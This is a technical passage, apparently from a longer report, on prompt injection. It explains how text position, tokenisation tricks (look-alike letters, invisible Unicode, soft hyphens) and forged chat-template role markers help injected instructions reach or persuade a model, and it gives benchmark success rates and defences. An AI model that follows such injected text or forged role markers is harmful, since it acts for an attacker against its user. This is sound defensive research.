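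Some newer tests show an advantage for the end but not clearly for the beginning. *RAG-Stress* (2026), a study of how models rely on retrieved evidence, compared beginning, middle and end positions on 300 questions for each of two models. Under a strict instruction, the two models' scores were 10.9 and 9.6 percentage points higher at the end than in the middle. The differences between beginning and middle were small enough to be chance, as were all the differences under a softer instruction. *MGAL* (2026) gave models long documents with blanks to fill in and varied the position of the instructions and answer options. Performance improved as the instructions came closer to the blank, so distance from the relevant text mattered as well as distance from the ends.

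### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large attention weight regardless of its meaning, as the first token does in many heads. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect in a two-layer network trained on data in which no position had an advantage.

They also cite three findings by other researchers that fit their theory, in which influence collects on tokens that every later token can reach. When each token could use only a fixed number of recent ones, the sink stayed on the first token of the whole sequence and didn't move to the start of each window. When several opening tokens formed a prefix that all later tokens could use, every token in the prefix became a sink. Replacing softmax with a function that can give a weight of exactly zero weakened the sinks.

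The match between the theorem and attention sinks is only suggestive, because the theorem concerns shares of influence that build up over many layers, whereas a sink is a large weight within a single layer. In the three-token example, the first token gained most of the influence without any head giving it extra weight. Another explanation for sinks is that heads learn during training to leave surplus weight on the first token.

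Attention sinks probably add little weight to a system prompt. The first token of a chat is normally a control token, so the extra attention goes to that token rather than to the developer's words.

### Long conversations

Users sometimes complain that an assistant gradually stops following its system prompt as a conversation gets longer. The theory gives some reason to expect this. Being at the beginning increases the system prompt's share of the influence, but that share still shrinks as text is added. In the two-layer formula without residual connections, a 60-token system prompt gets nearly 10% of the influence in a context of 3,072 tokens and about 1.4% in one ten times as long. If all tokens had equal influence, its share would fall from 2% to 0.2%.

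The experimental evidence is indirect. *MGAL* shows that distance from an instruction can hurt performance. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested how length affects models that review research papers. Some of the papers contained an injected demand for a high score. The test kept the injected text the same and changed only how much of the paper surrounded it, apart from a small adjustment to the reviewing instructions. An undefended model gave the high score in 92% of cases with only the abstract and in 98% with the full paper. MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to ignore instructions in data, went from 0% to 78%.

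The original instruction may have lost influence as the paper grew, or the defence may have learned from short inputs and failed on long ones. Neither experiment tested a system prompt over many turns of conversation, where the model's earlier replies also accumulate and may reinforce or weaken the instructions.

### Moving the same injected text

Position bias might seem to explain prompt injection, because a web page that an agent has just fetched comes last in the context, directly before the reply, where text carries more weight. Some applications therefore repeat the user's instructions after the data.

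However, the system prompt also has a favoured position, and being near the start helps mark it as a system prompt. In the two-layer example with residual connections, its 60 tokens get about 3.4% of the influence, while the 20 tokens of an instruction embedded halfway through the context get about 0.4%. If position decided which instruction the model followed, instructions hidden in the middle of a page would rarely work.

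Several experiments have put the same injected text in different places. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 long tasks and counted only runs in which the agent read the injected text. Its figures below are for GPT-5.4 in coding and office workflows and for GPT-4o in other tool use. Those from *LongPIBench* are for Llama 3.1 8B on 100 synthetic documents per task, so small differences may be due to chance. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) took ten software projects and placed a line in each one's README, the file that usually introduces a project. One version of the line was plain text, and the other imitated the model's role markers.

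| Experiment | Beginning of the document | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, coding | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, office workflows | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Guo and colleagues, tool use | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues, CV screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues, email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
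| Liu and colleagues, code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |
| *Workspace Topology*, plain text | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| *Workspace Topology*, imitated role markers | 6% | 7% | 20% |

The end has an advantage in several rows, most clearly in tool use, and Guo and colleagues attribute this to its closeness to the agent's next action. But in *LongPIBench*, text in the middle worked about as well as text at the end, and in code review it worked far better than text at the beginning.

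The README experiment shows that the effect of position can depend on wording. Commands in plain text became less effective towards the end of the file, while those with imitated role markers became more effective. *Workspace Topology* suggests that an agent that has read most of a file already treats it as documentation, so it is less likely to follow a late command in plain text. An imitated marker may counter this by making the line look like the start of a new message. The test covered only ten projects, but a general preference for late text can't produce opposite trends in the same files.

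*Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies attacks that plant false entries in an agent's long-term memory, found another pattern. For Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the success rate on one measure was 6% when the text came before the document, 61% when it was a quarter of the way in and 58% when it was in the middle. Rates for GPT-5.5 were much lower and varied only modestly with position. The tests used a defence and attacks tuned against the target, so the pattern may partly reflect how the defence and the attacks interacted.

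The beginning of a document can also fall late in the context, because an agent may have read twenty files before it opens the one with the injection. Guo and colleagues varied the order in which an agent visited four office applications, testing all 24 orders over 1,440 runs, and found little difference in success. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that injections worked better in the later fields of a tool's response, but also when the agent met them earlier in its task. An early injection has more steps left in which to take effect, which may outweigh any loss from being further back in the context.

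The kind of file mattered more than where the injected text appeared within it. In one type of attack, GPT-5.4 followed the injected text in 86% of cases when it was in a README file, 61% when it was in a to-do list, 30% when it was in a data file and 19% when it was in program code. Averaged over all the coding attacks, README files and to-do lists were 2.6 times as effective as code and data files. GPT-4o followed injected text on web pages and in reviews in 55–64% of cases, depending on the area of the task, and in emails in 19–36%. The most effective locations also varied between models, although all the models read the same text.

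The task itself may partly explain the README result. Guo and colleagues began every coding task by asking the agent to look through the project's files, including any setup notes, requirements and documentation. Such a request from the user gives the documentation some authority, so an agent could reasonably take instructions in a README file more seriously than a sentence in a data file.

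## How tokenisation splits and disguises text

The tokeniser splits text into tokens before attention or position has any effect. It uses only spelling, not what a word means or who wrote it. A change that a reader would hardly notice, such as a missing space, can therefore give the model quite different input. Some of these changes can hide an injected instruction from people and filters, which raises the question of how much tokenisation contributes to prompt injection.

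### Byte-pair encoding

Most current language models use a tokeniser based on byte-pair encoding (BPE). Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 among them. Philip Gage published the method in 1994 as a way to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation systems, which typically had a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and couldn't translate a word outside it. With BPE, a system can build an unfamiliar word from familiar pieces. In the paper's toy example, a tokeniser trained on "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" splits the new word "lower" into "low" and "er".

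Sennrich and colleagues started from single characters. Many newer tokenisers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a vocabulary that includes all of them can represent any text. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and most Chinese characters three. Training the tokeniser then goes like this:

1. Split every word in a large collection of text into bytes, which are the first tokens.
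2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and record the merge as a rule.
4. Go back to step 2 until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* uses a tiny collection in which "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The first four merges are as follows, with dots between tokens.

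| Merge | Count | hug | pug | pun | bun | hugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u + g | 20 | h·ug | p·ug | p·u·n | b·u·n | h·ug·s |
| u + n | 16 | h·ug | p·ug | p·un | b·un | h·ug·s |
| h + ug | 15 | hug | p·ug | p·un | b·un | hug·s |
| p + un | 12 | hug | p·ug | pun | b·un | hug·s |

Each merge changes the later counts. At the start, "p" and "u" appeared side by side 17 times, more often than "u" and "n". The first merge made the "u" in "pug" part of "ug", so the count for "p" and "u" fell to 12.

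To tokenise new text, the tokeniser splits it into bytes and applies the rules in the order it learned them. The word "thug", which isn't in the collection, starts as t·h·u·g, becomes t·h·ug under the first rule and ends as t·hug under the third. It now contains the token for "hug", although the two words are unrelated in meaning. "Hug" becomes H·ug, because a capital H is a different byte and no rule covers it. The misspelling "hgu" stays in three pieces.

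Real vocabularies are far larger. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports 128,256 entries for Llama 3.1 8B and 248,320 for Qwen3.8-27B. At that size, most common English words are single tokens, but the rules still operate only on spelling.

### Spaces, numbers, typing errors and languages

Because a word's token usually includes the space before it, a word at the start of a text gets a different token ID from the same word in mid-sentence. Tokenisers also split numbers rather arbitrarily. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows a tokeniser that uses one token for 127 but two each for 677 and 804.

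A typing error can break up a familiar word. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, tests errors such as "doctro" for "doctor", missing spaces, and scanning errors that replace the letter O with a zero. Tokenisers that keep whole words as single tokens were more vulnerable to such errors, because one wrong character replaces a familiar token with an unfamiliar combination, while those with smaller pieces split the text more consistently. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that changing one character disturbs the token sequence far more than dropping a whole word, because the tokeniser has to split the changed word again, while the words around a dropped word keep their usual tokens.

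How finely a tokeniser splits text also depends on the language, because all languages share one vocabulary and English takes up a large part of it. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) found in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* that Qwen's tokeniser splits text in Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and six other languages almost into single characters. A Tamil web page therefore needs many more tokens per word than an English one and leaves the system prompt with a smaller share of the context.

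### Canonical and other splits

The canonical tokenisation of a string is the split that the tokeniser produces. Other sequences of tokens from the same vocabulary can spell the same string. A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps, each of which may or may not be a token boundary, so there are up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ splits, or up to 64 for the seven-letter word "penguin". *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives p·enguin as Llama 3's canonical split and peng·uin as a valid alternative.

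A string often has fewer usable splits than the formula gives, because every piece must be in the vocabulary. With the four merges above, "hugs" has eight possible splits but only three usable ones: hug·s, h·ug·s and h·u·g·s.

Training uses canonical splits almost exclusively. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could still handle other splits, using 20 benchmarks and three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They kept the text the same but replaced the canonical split with either a random, finer one or single characters. The table gives the share of its normal score that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

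| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that did better on ordinary text also lost less accuracy. Some drops were steeper than the average, though. On a set of pronoun puzzles, Qwen's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 45.8% when the text was split into single characters.

For some tasks, other splits worked better than the canonical one. Llama 3.1 groups long numbers in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100·000·0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, as people do with commas, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting words into single characters also helped it count letters.

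The models seem to interpret unusual splits as misspellings. The base and chat-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B could both repeat an unusually split word correctly about nine times out of ten. But when the researchers paired such a word with a real misspelling and asked which was misspelled, the two versions chose correctly in 48% and 56% of cases, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Base models copied the imagined mistakes and produced text full of mangled words, whereas chat models replied in normal English. Zheng and colleagues traced this difference to the way chat training separates the turns of a conversation. They trained a small base model on requests and replies in a chat template, then gave it requests split into single characters. About 79% of the words in its replies were common English words, compared with 7% when they trained it on the same requests and replies without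 the template. Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels also worked, so the exact form of the markers wasn't essential. With labelled turns, the model could learn to write a reply without continuing the style of the request.

English is an easy case. Ghosh and Jyothi tested random splits in 27 languages. On average, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8% of its normal score, while Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. Scores fell more in languages that the tokeniser already breaks into many pieces. Longer input doesn't explain most of this effect, which largely remained when they used only splits within 5% of the canonical length.

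Developers can also train a model on varied splits. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tried this with a Llama model of about a billion parameters on puzzles about the letters in words. Random splits reduced the accuracy of the canonically trained version by 29.8%, but barely changed the accuracy of versions trained on enough variation. Ghosh and Jyothi got a weaker result with Qwen3 8B on general multiple-choice questions. After training on up to 30 differently split copies of each English example, its accuracy on random splits rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, but its accuracy on canonical splits rose slightly more, so the relative gap stayed at about 8.6%.

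Geh and colleagues found that safety training is weaker on unusual splits than on canonical ones. But a web page's author can't choose the split directly, because the application receives the page as a string and splits it canonically with its own tokeniser.

### Rarely trained tokens

Sometimes the canonical split itself contains a token that the model handles badly. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) links this problem to training the tokeniser separately from the model, usually on less text. A string that is common in the tokeniser's data but rare in the model's gets its own token, and training hardly adjusts that token's vector.

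Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", the name of an icon library. When asked about it, a model described a game about building forts. Adding a space after "fort" changes the tokens, and the model then described the library correctly.

One way to look for rarely trained tokens is to ask a model to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17.17% of the tokens failed at least one of these tests, and in Qwen3.8-27B 11.86% did. These figures probably overstate the number of rarely trained tokens, since a model can be bad at counting letters even in familiar words.

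Deleting the merge rules that produce the faulty tokens raised the overall failure rate. For example, the tokeniser forms the faulty token "rastructure" as a step in building "Infrastructure", so deleting its rule broke a word that had worked before. Tang and colleagues instead left the tokeniser unchanged and replaced each faulty token with the best alternative split they could find. Across ten models, this repaired 85.10% of the faulty tokens.

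### What the person, the filter and the model receive

A person sees characters on a screen, while a filter, which checks text before it reaches the assistant's model, receives the string. If the filter is itself a language model, its own tokeniser turns the string into tokens, which may differ from those the assistant's model receives. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical café web page that mentions cocoa. A soft hyphen is a normally invisible character that tells a browser where it may break a long word.

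| How the page writes the word | What a person sees | Result of a simple search for "cocoa" | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | cocoa | Match | The usual tokens |
| With a Cyrillic "а" at the end | cocoa | No match | Different tokens, at least for the end of the word |
| With a soft hyphen in the middle | cocoa | No match | Pieces of the word with extra bytes between them |
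| In Morse code | Dots and dashes | No match | Tokens for dots and dashes |

A capable model will probably still recognise "cocoa" despite the Cyrillic letter or the soft hyphen, since it handles misspellings in much the same way. It may also decode the Morse, which most visitors and simple filters can't do.

Many characters besides the soft hyphen are invisible on screen. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has categories for control and formatting characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 of them in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found that 130 had no visible effect in any of the three, though some of these may show up in other programs. Tokenisers still convert such characters into token numbers, according to *Out of Sight* (2026), so they can affect the model's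 input.

A model can receive invisible text without following it. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models trivia questions in which invisible characters encoded an instruction to give a different answer. With no tools and no hint of the hidden text, the models gave the hidden answer in at most 1.1% of cases. With a tool for running code but still no hint, they gave it in 0% to 11% of cases.

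The rate came close to 100% only for some models that had both the tool and a hint about the hidden text. As Graves acknowledges, someone who controls only a document can't add such a hint to the system prompt. The low rates are therefore a better guide to how models would handle a hidden line on a web page than the high ones, which show what a model can decode when told to look. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, and might need less help.

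### Cleaning the text and matching the tokenisers

An application can remove some of these differences before the text reaches the filter or the model. Unicode normalisation converts equivalent ways of storing a character into one form. For example, "é" can be stored as a single character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. A stronger type of normalisation also replaces typographic variants, such as the wide Latin letters used in Japanese typesetting, with ordinary letters. This can change the meaning of text, since it also turns 5² into 52.

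Unicode normalisation does not convert a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one, because Unicode treats them as different letters. It also leaves soft hyphens in place. An application can use a table of look-alikes to convert the letters, but it then has to avoid damaging genuine Russian text.

Stripping invisible characters removes the text hidden in them. Graves considers removal at the tokeniser the most robust defence, because the model then never receives the hidden text. But some invisible characters have legitimate uses. Several Indian scripts need them to join letters correctly, and a family emoji may consist of several people joined by invisible characters. Graves therefore recommends removing only the patterns known to encode hidden text, so text hidden with an unlisted pattern could still reach the model.

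Stripping also misses ordinary letters hidden by formatting. The invisible line in David C's example CV could be white text on a white page, and its characters would be no different from those in the visible text.

If the filter is a language model, it can use the same tokeniser as the assistant. Geh and colleagues note that the safety filter LlamaGuard shares its tokeniser with Llama 3, and ShieldGemma shares its with Gemma 2. A shared tokeniser splits the same string the same way for both, but it ties the filter to one family of models, so an application that switches models may need a new filter. Even with identical tokens, a small filter may fail to decode something that a larger model can. The application also has to send both the same cleaned text, because if it cleans only the filter's copy, the original characters still reach the assistant.

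A service that accepts tokens directly can also convert them back to a string and tokenise it again, which restores the canonical split. This may lose information, because some different tokens stand for the same string. Gemma 2, for instance, has two token numbers for the letter "q" and 8,381 such pairs in total.

### Whether tokenisation causes prompt injection

Plainly written prompt injections have worked from the beginning, so the attack does not depend on strange characters or unusual splits. Riley Goodside's 2022 examples used ordinary sentences, and so did the release notes that made Willison's documentation chatbot answer as a gerbil. Graves cites a test by Qiusi Zhan and colleagues in which agents based on GPT-4 were vulnerable to injected instructions 24% of the time.

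These results aren't directly comparable with the 1.1% for invisible text, because the models and tasks differ. Still, disguise seems to make an instruction harder for the model to follow. Zheng and colleagues found that scores generally fell as splits became finer, and most models in Graves's tests ignored hidden text unless they had help. A disguised injection has to be obscure enough to get past the filter but clear enough for the model to follow. This is easier with stronger models, which tend to handle unusual input better. An application that upgrades its model but keeps its old filter may let through more text that only the model can decode.

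Tokenisation contributes to prompt injection mainly by helping text escape notice, except in systems where ordinary text can turn into control tokens. It does little to explain why a model follows a plainly worded instruction on a web page, because the instruction gets essentially the same tokens as it would if the user had typed it. The string never contained any information about its author, so the tokeniser had none to remove. The application has that information and can pass it on through the chat template.

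### Byte-level models

Some models work directly on bytes instead of using a learned vocabulary. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes several, including ByT5, which is more robust to noise and spelling variation than models with ordinary tokenisers. The main drawback is that the input becomes longer. A 200-token sentence becomes about 1,000 bytes, and at that rate the 3,000-token web page would become 15,000 bytes. With standard attention, an input five times as long requires about 25 times as many comparisons between positions.

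Newer designs reduce this computation by grouping bytes. The Byte Latent Transformer groups them according to how hard the next byte is to predict. According to *Kronecker Embeddings*, it matches models that use tokenisers at scale.

A model that processes single bytes has no merge rules, so no alternative splits and no rarely trained tokens like "fortawesome". Grouping bytes may bring back some sensitivity to small changes, since an unexpected character could shift the group boundaries. In either design, a Cyrillic "а" still has different bytes from a Latin "a", a soft hyphen is part of the input, and the model may still decode Morse code that a filter can't.

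Plainly written injections should still work against a byte-level assistant, because it would also receive everything as one sequence and need markers to show where each part begins. This is an inference from the design, not a measured result.

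## Role markers and how they can be forged

The role labels in a chat template are reliable only if the application alone can produce the control tokens that mark them. With most open models, a web page in the input can also produce these tokens by containing the right characters, unless the application prevents it.

### A reserved number and its printed form

A control token is a reserved number in the model's vocabulary. Developers give it a printed form, often a word between angle brackets and vertical bars, so people can read and write templates. The model receives only the number, which it uses to look up a vector learned in training.

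*SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that opens the assistant's turn with the marker `<|assistant|>`, token 32001. When Willison switched off the recognition of control tokens, the tokeniser turned the same characters into six ordinary tokens (529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958), one for each bracket and bar and two for the word "assistant".

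Both versions look identical on screen. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that the application's logs also show the same string for both, so a developer who reads them can't tell which version the model received.

### How a web page can create a boundary

Many tokenisers begin by looking for the printed forms of control tokens and replacing each with its reserved number. Only then do they apply byte-pair encoding to the rest. This causes trouble if an application does things in the following order:

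1. It fetches a web page as a string.
2. It adds printed markers around the page and joins all the messages into one long string.
3. It tokenises the whole string.

At step 3, the tokeniser cannot distinguish markers added by the template from markers already on the page. Suppose the 3,000-token page in the earlier example contains the printed markers that end a tool message and open a user message. The model then receives a real boundary in the middle of the page, and everything after it is labelled as the user's.

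The repair is to tokenise the content of each message separately, as plain text, and add the control tokens afterwards:

(number that opens the message) + encode(content) + (number that closes it)

*Control Tokens*, a documentation page from the French AI company Mistral, describes this change in the company's products. Mistral's first tokeniser treated role markers as ordinary text, so a user could type one and break the template. Later versions insert the markers' reserved numbers directly, so the same characters typed by a user become ordinary tokens.

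Another option is to delete marker text from the content, but some pages, such as tutorials on chat templates, include it for good reasons. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) asked five models to copy, count or edit text that contained their own markers. With standard tokenisation, the models succeeded in 8.5% of cases, partly because copying a marker can mean outputting the token that ends the reply. Deleting the markers reduced the success rate to 2.2%, while encoding the content separately raised it to 59.9%.

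### What current software does

Since August 2023, Hugging Face's library has had an option that splits control tokens into ordinary ones. Willison thought the library's function for filling in chat templates should handle the problem by itself, but he wanted confirmation.

Yang and colleagues' results contradict this. They tested the tokenisers of 256 popular chat models, and all of them turned some marker text in a user's message into a control token. 99.6% also did so through the template function. With the splitting option switched on, 56.6% of the tokenisers still had the problem.

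The option covers only tokens that a model's configuration lists as special. Many configurations leave out the markers agents depend on, those for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The option failed on 84.7% of Qwen's tokenisers and 72.2% of DeepSeek's, but on none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI. Zhan and colleagues found the same gap in 33 of 67 distinct configurations. They also tested six markers in version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a common program for running open models. All six reached the model as control tokens, whether they came from a user's message or a tool result.

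Developers who write their own fix can easily get it wrong. Zhan and colleagues describe a shortcut that skips the search for control tokens by calling the merge rules directly. It seems to work on the markers, but it skips other steps too, so it drops leading spaces and loses emoji completely.

Yang and colleagues instead made a copy of the tokeniser for message content and removed only the table of control tokens from it. They tried 16,415 altered versions of markers, and none produced a control token, compared with 5.1% under the splitting option. Ordinary prompts produced exactly the same tokens as before, so the repair doesn't require retraining the model.

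Hosted services are harder to check because customers send text and don't see the resulting tokens. Some reject input that contains the printed form of a control token. But in 2023, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini found a related bug in ChatGPT that involved the marker for the end of a document. He guessed that the service's code stopped a reply only at the marker for the end of a conversation.

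### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

Willison's post relays a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called the joined-string error equivalent to SQL injection. The comparison is accurate for the error itself. The usual fix for SQL injection is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's input separately. Tokenising content separately protects the template in much the same way, but the comparison does not hold beyond that.

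| Premise | SQL database | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The program joins trusted and untrusted text into one string | True of a vulnerable website | True of an application that joins messages before tokenising them |
| Certain characters can change the structure of that string | True, for example quotation marks | True of the printed forms of control tokens |
| Handling the content separately protects the structure | True with a parameterised query | True with separate tokenisation |
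| An inexact imitation of the structure has no effect | True, because the database follows exact rules | False, because the model may treat it as a boundary |
| The system won't carry out a command in the content | True with a parameterised query | False, because the model may follow text that it receives as data |

If a visitor types a command into a search box that uses a parameterised query, the database searches for those words instead of running them as a command. A correct "tool" label on a web page gives a language model information about the page, but the model can still follow an instruction there.

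Yang and colleagues tested an injection that used no markers. It succeeded in 62.5% of cases with standard tokenisation and 62.4% with their repair.

### What forged markers add to an injection

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) compares plain injections with injections formatted in the target model's own template. It tests nine models on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, a benchmark that checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading a simulated tool result. The table gives attack success rates for the six open models.

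| Model | InjecAgent, plain | InjecAgent, template | AgentDojo, plain | AgentDojo, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| Grok-2 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% |
| Average | 15.1% | 45.9% | 5.2% | 32.1% |

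Forging role markers barely changed Grok-2's results on InjecAgent. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model's template has weak role markers, so imitating them gives an instruction little extra authority.

Another attack used an invented conversation in which the assistant had already agreed to the attacker's request. On InjecAgent, it succeeded in an average of 7.7% of cases as plain text and 52.3% with template markers. The persuasive content had little effect without the markers, which made it look like a real exchange.

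Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Separator Injection Attack*, tested a simpler change on Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They put two harmless tasks into one user message, with or without an extra user marker between them, and scored the models' preference from 1 (only the first task) to −1 (only the last). Without the marker, the average was 0.25, a slight preference for the first task. With it, the average was −0.91, so the models almost always ignored the first task.

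This is reasonable behaviour in an ordinary chat, where the newest user message is usually the one to answer. It also gives an attacker's text an advantage if a marker makes that text look like the newest message. Li and colleagues added role markers to three types of handwritten injection and tested them on seven language tasks. The attacks' success rate rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points. In one set of tests on Qwen2-7B, where the attacker wanted the model to output a fixed phrase, the rate rose from 29% to 98%.

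Neither study shows whether the control tokens themselves caused the difference. Chang and colleagues used online services and couldn't see how those services tokenised the markers. Adding a marker also changes the visible text, which may influence a model even if the tokeniser treats the marker as ordinary text.

### The same characters as different tokens

Zhan and colleagues separated these two effects by running open models themselves and controlling the tokeniser. They kept every character of an injection the same and changed only whether its forged markers became control tokens or ordinary ones. Using ordinary tokens made the input 7 to 33 tokens longer, so the researchers split other words more finely in the control-token version to match the length. The table gives success rates on 400 InjecAgent cases in which the attacker wanted the agent to use a harmful tool. In the plain version,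 role names appeared as ordinary words.

| Model | Plain role names | Markers as ordinary tokens | Markers as control tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% |

In three of the four models, most of the attack's success depended on the reserved numbers. In Llama 3.1, markers made of ordinary tokens worked less well than plain role names. In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, text that looked like the markers was enough for most of the effect.

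In an earlier experiment on Qwen3-8B, Deng and colleagues found no effect from splitting the markers. They measured the probability that the model would call the attacker's tool, which fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues argue that this measure was already too close to its maximum to reveal a difference. When they split the markers in the same way but counted successful attacks, the success rate fell by 54 percentage points.

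To find out why control tokens work, they replaced only the vectors at the marker positions. In Llama 3.1, the success rate stayed at 96.1% with the vector of an unrelated control token. It was 58.4% with the average vector of the marker's ordinary pieces, but 98.4% with the vector of the most similar single ordinary token. The reserved number therefore matters because of the vector it selects, and some ordinary tokens have vectors that work just as well.

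This limits what correct encoding can achieve against an adaptive attack. Zhan and colleagues searched more than 100 alternative spellings for each model and found some that nearly restored the original success rates. Against Llama 3.1, the best spelling had a success rate of 92.2%, compared with 98.0% when control tokens were available.

The repair's benefit also depends on the system prompt. Yang and colleagues first tested five models with system prompts that only stated the task. On average, a forged user turn succeeded in 99.9% of cases with standard tokenisation and 92.8% with their repair. The researchers then added a sentence telling the models to treat the user message as data. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the success rate of plain injections to 4.1%, but a forged turn still succeeded in 98.3% of cases. The repair lowered the forged turn's success rate to 50.0%. In Ministral 3 8B, it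 lowered that rate from 99.0% to 23.3%.

The repair helped against only some types of forgery. With the basic system prompts, forged system messages succeeded more often after the repair (68.0%, up from 46.9%). The control tokens were gone, but their printed forms remained in the user's message, and the models were more likely to comply with text there.

### Why imitations still work

A model could identify roles reliably by finding the most recent control token that opens a message and reading the role name after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a two-layer transformer could do this. But ordinary training conversations contain no forged markers, so less reliable methods give the same answers on them. For example, a model can treat anything that looks like a message boundary as real, or assume that a short request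 comes from the user. Training doesn't correct either habit until it includes examples where the habit leads to a mistake.

Before chat training, models have also read plenty of dialogue with plain speaker labels. In one of Li and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, adding labels made of ordinary words raised the attack success rate from 5% to 90%. Qwen3-8B seems to infer roles from marker text partly through its written reasoning. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed that reasoning, the success rate fell from 75.3% to 35.8% for markers made of ordinary tokens but rose slightly for real control tokens.

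Injections in another model's chat template succeed most often when that template resembles the target's own. On InjecAgent, Kimi-K2 followed 15.6% of plain injections, 53.7% of those in Qwen3's template and 67.3% of those in its own. The two templates share an end-of-message marker, so a real control token may explain part of the success of Qwen3's template. GLM-4.5 followed at most 0.3% of injections in other models' templates, compared with 57.2% in its own. When Chang and colleagues replaced letters in the markers with look-alikes from other alphabets, the success rate fell to about that of plain injections in all three models they tested. In the models' internal representations, the altered templates were further from the original than any other model's template was.

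Closed models can also be vulnerable to chat templates from related open models. On AgentDojo, plain injections succeeded against GPT-4o 6.4% of the time, but injections that used gpt-oss's template succeeded 40.1% of the time. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the two models' templates are similar, though they couldn't inspect GPT-4o's.

Newer models are still vulnerable. Edelman and colleagues tested injections that combined imitated markers with text written like a user's request. They compared these with the same requests from the real user, because a model may refuse a harmful request from anyone. On one group of AgentDojo tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the injected requests and 28.6% of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 47.8% and 49.8%. The gap was larger for Claude Sonnet 5, at 43.2% and 65.5%.

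These results show that injected text can pass for a user's request, but they don't show how much the forged markers contribute, because the comparison doesn't include an injection without them. The tests also let the attacker insert any characters into a tool result, whereas some applications would filter or alter them.

Edelman and colleagues then tested the two cues separately by asking models whether a passage had come from a tool. Each passage was either misleading content without fake markers or random web text surrounded by fake markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about misleading content but often wrong about fake markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content.

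Training a model to ignore one cue, either content or role markers, may leave it dependent on the other. In a small transformer that Edelman and colleagues trained from scratch, chat training produced a model that relied on content and ignored fake markers. Further training against misleading content fixed that weakness, but the model then relied on markers, even fake ones.

Qwen3.5-27B, which both cues could mislead completely, showed a similar limit. After training on misleading content, it handled new examples of that kind well. But its accuracy on fake markers reached at most 36.2%, and it didn't improve on imitations of its own template. Training on fake markers gave no protection against misleading content.

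## How a model infers who is speaking

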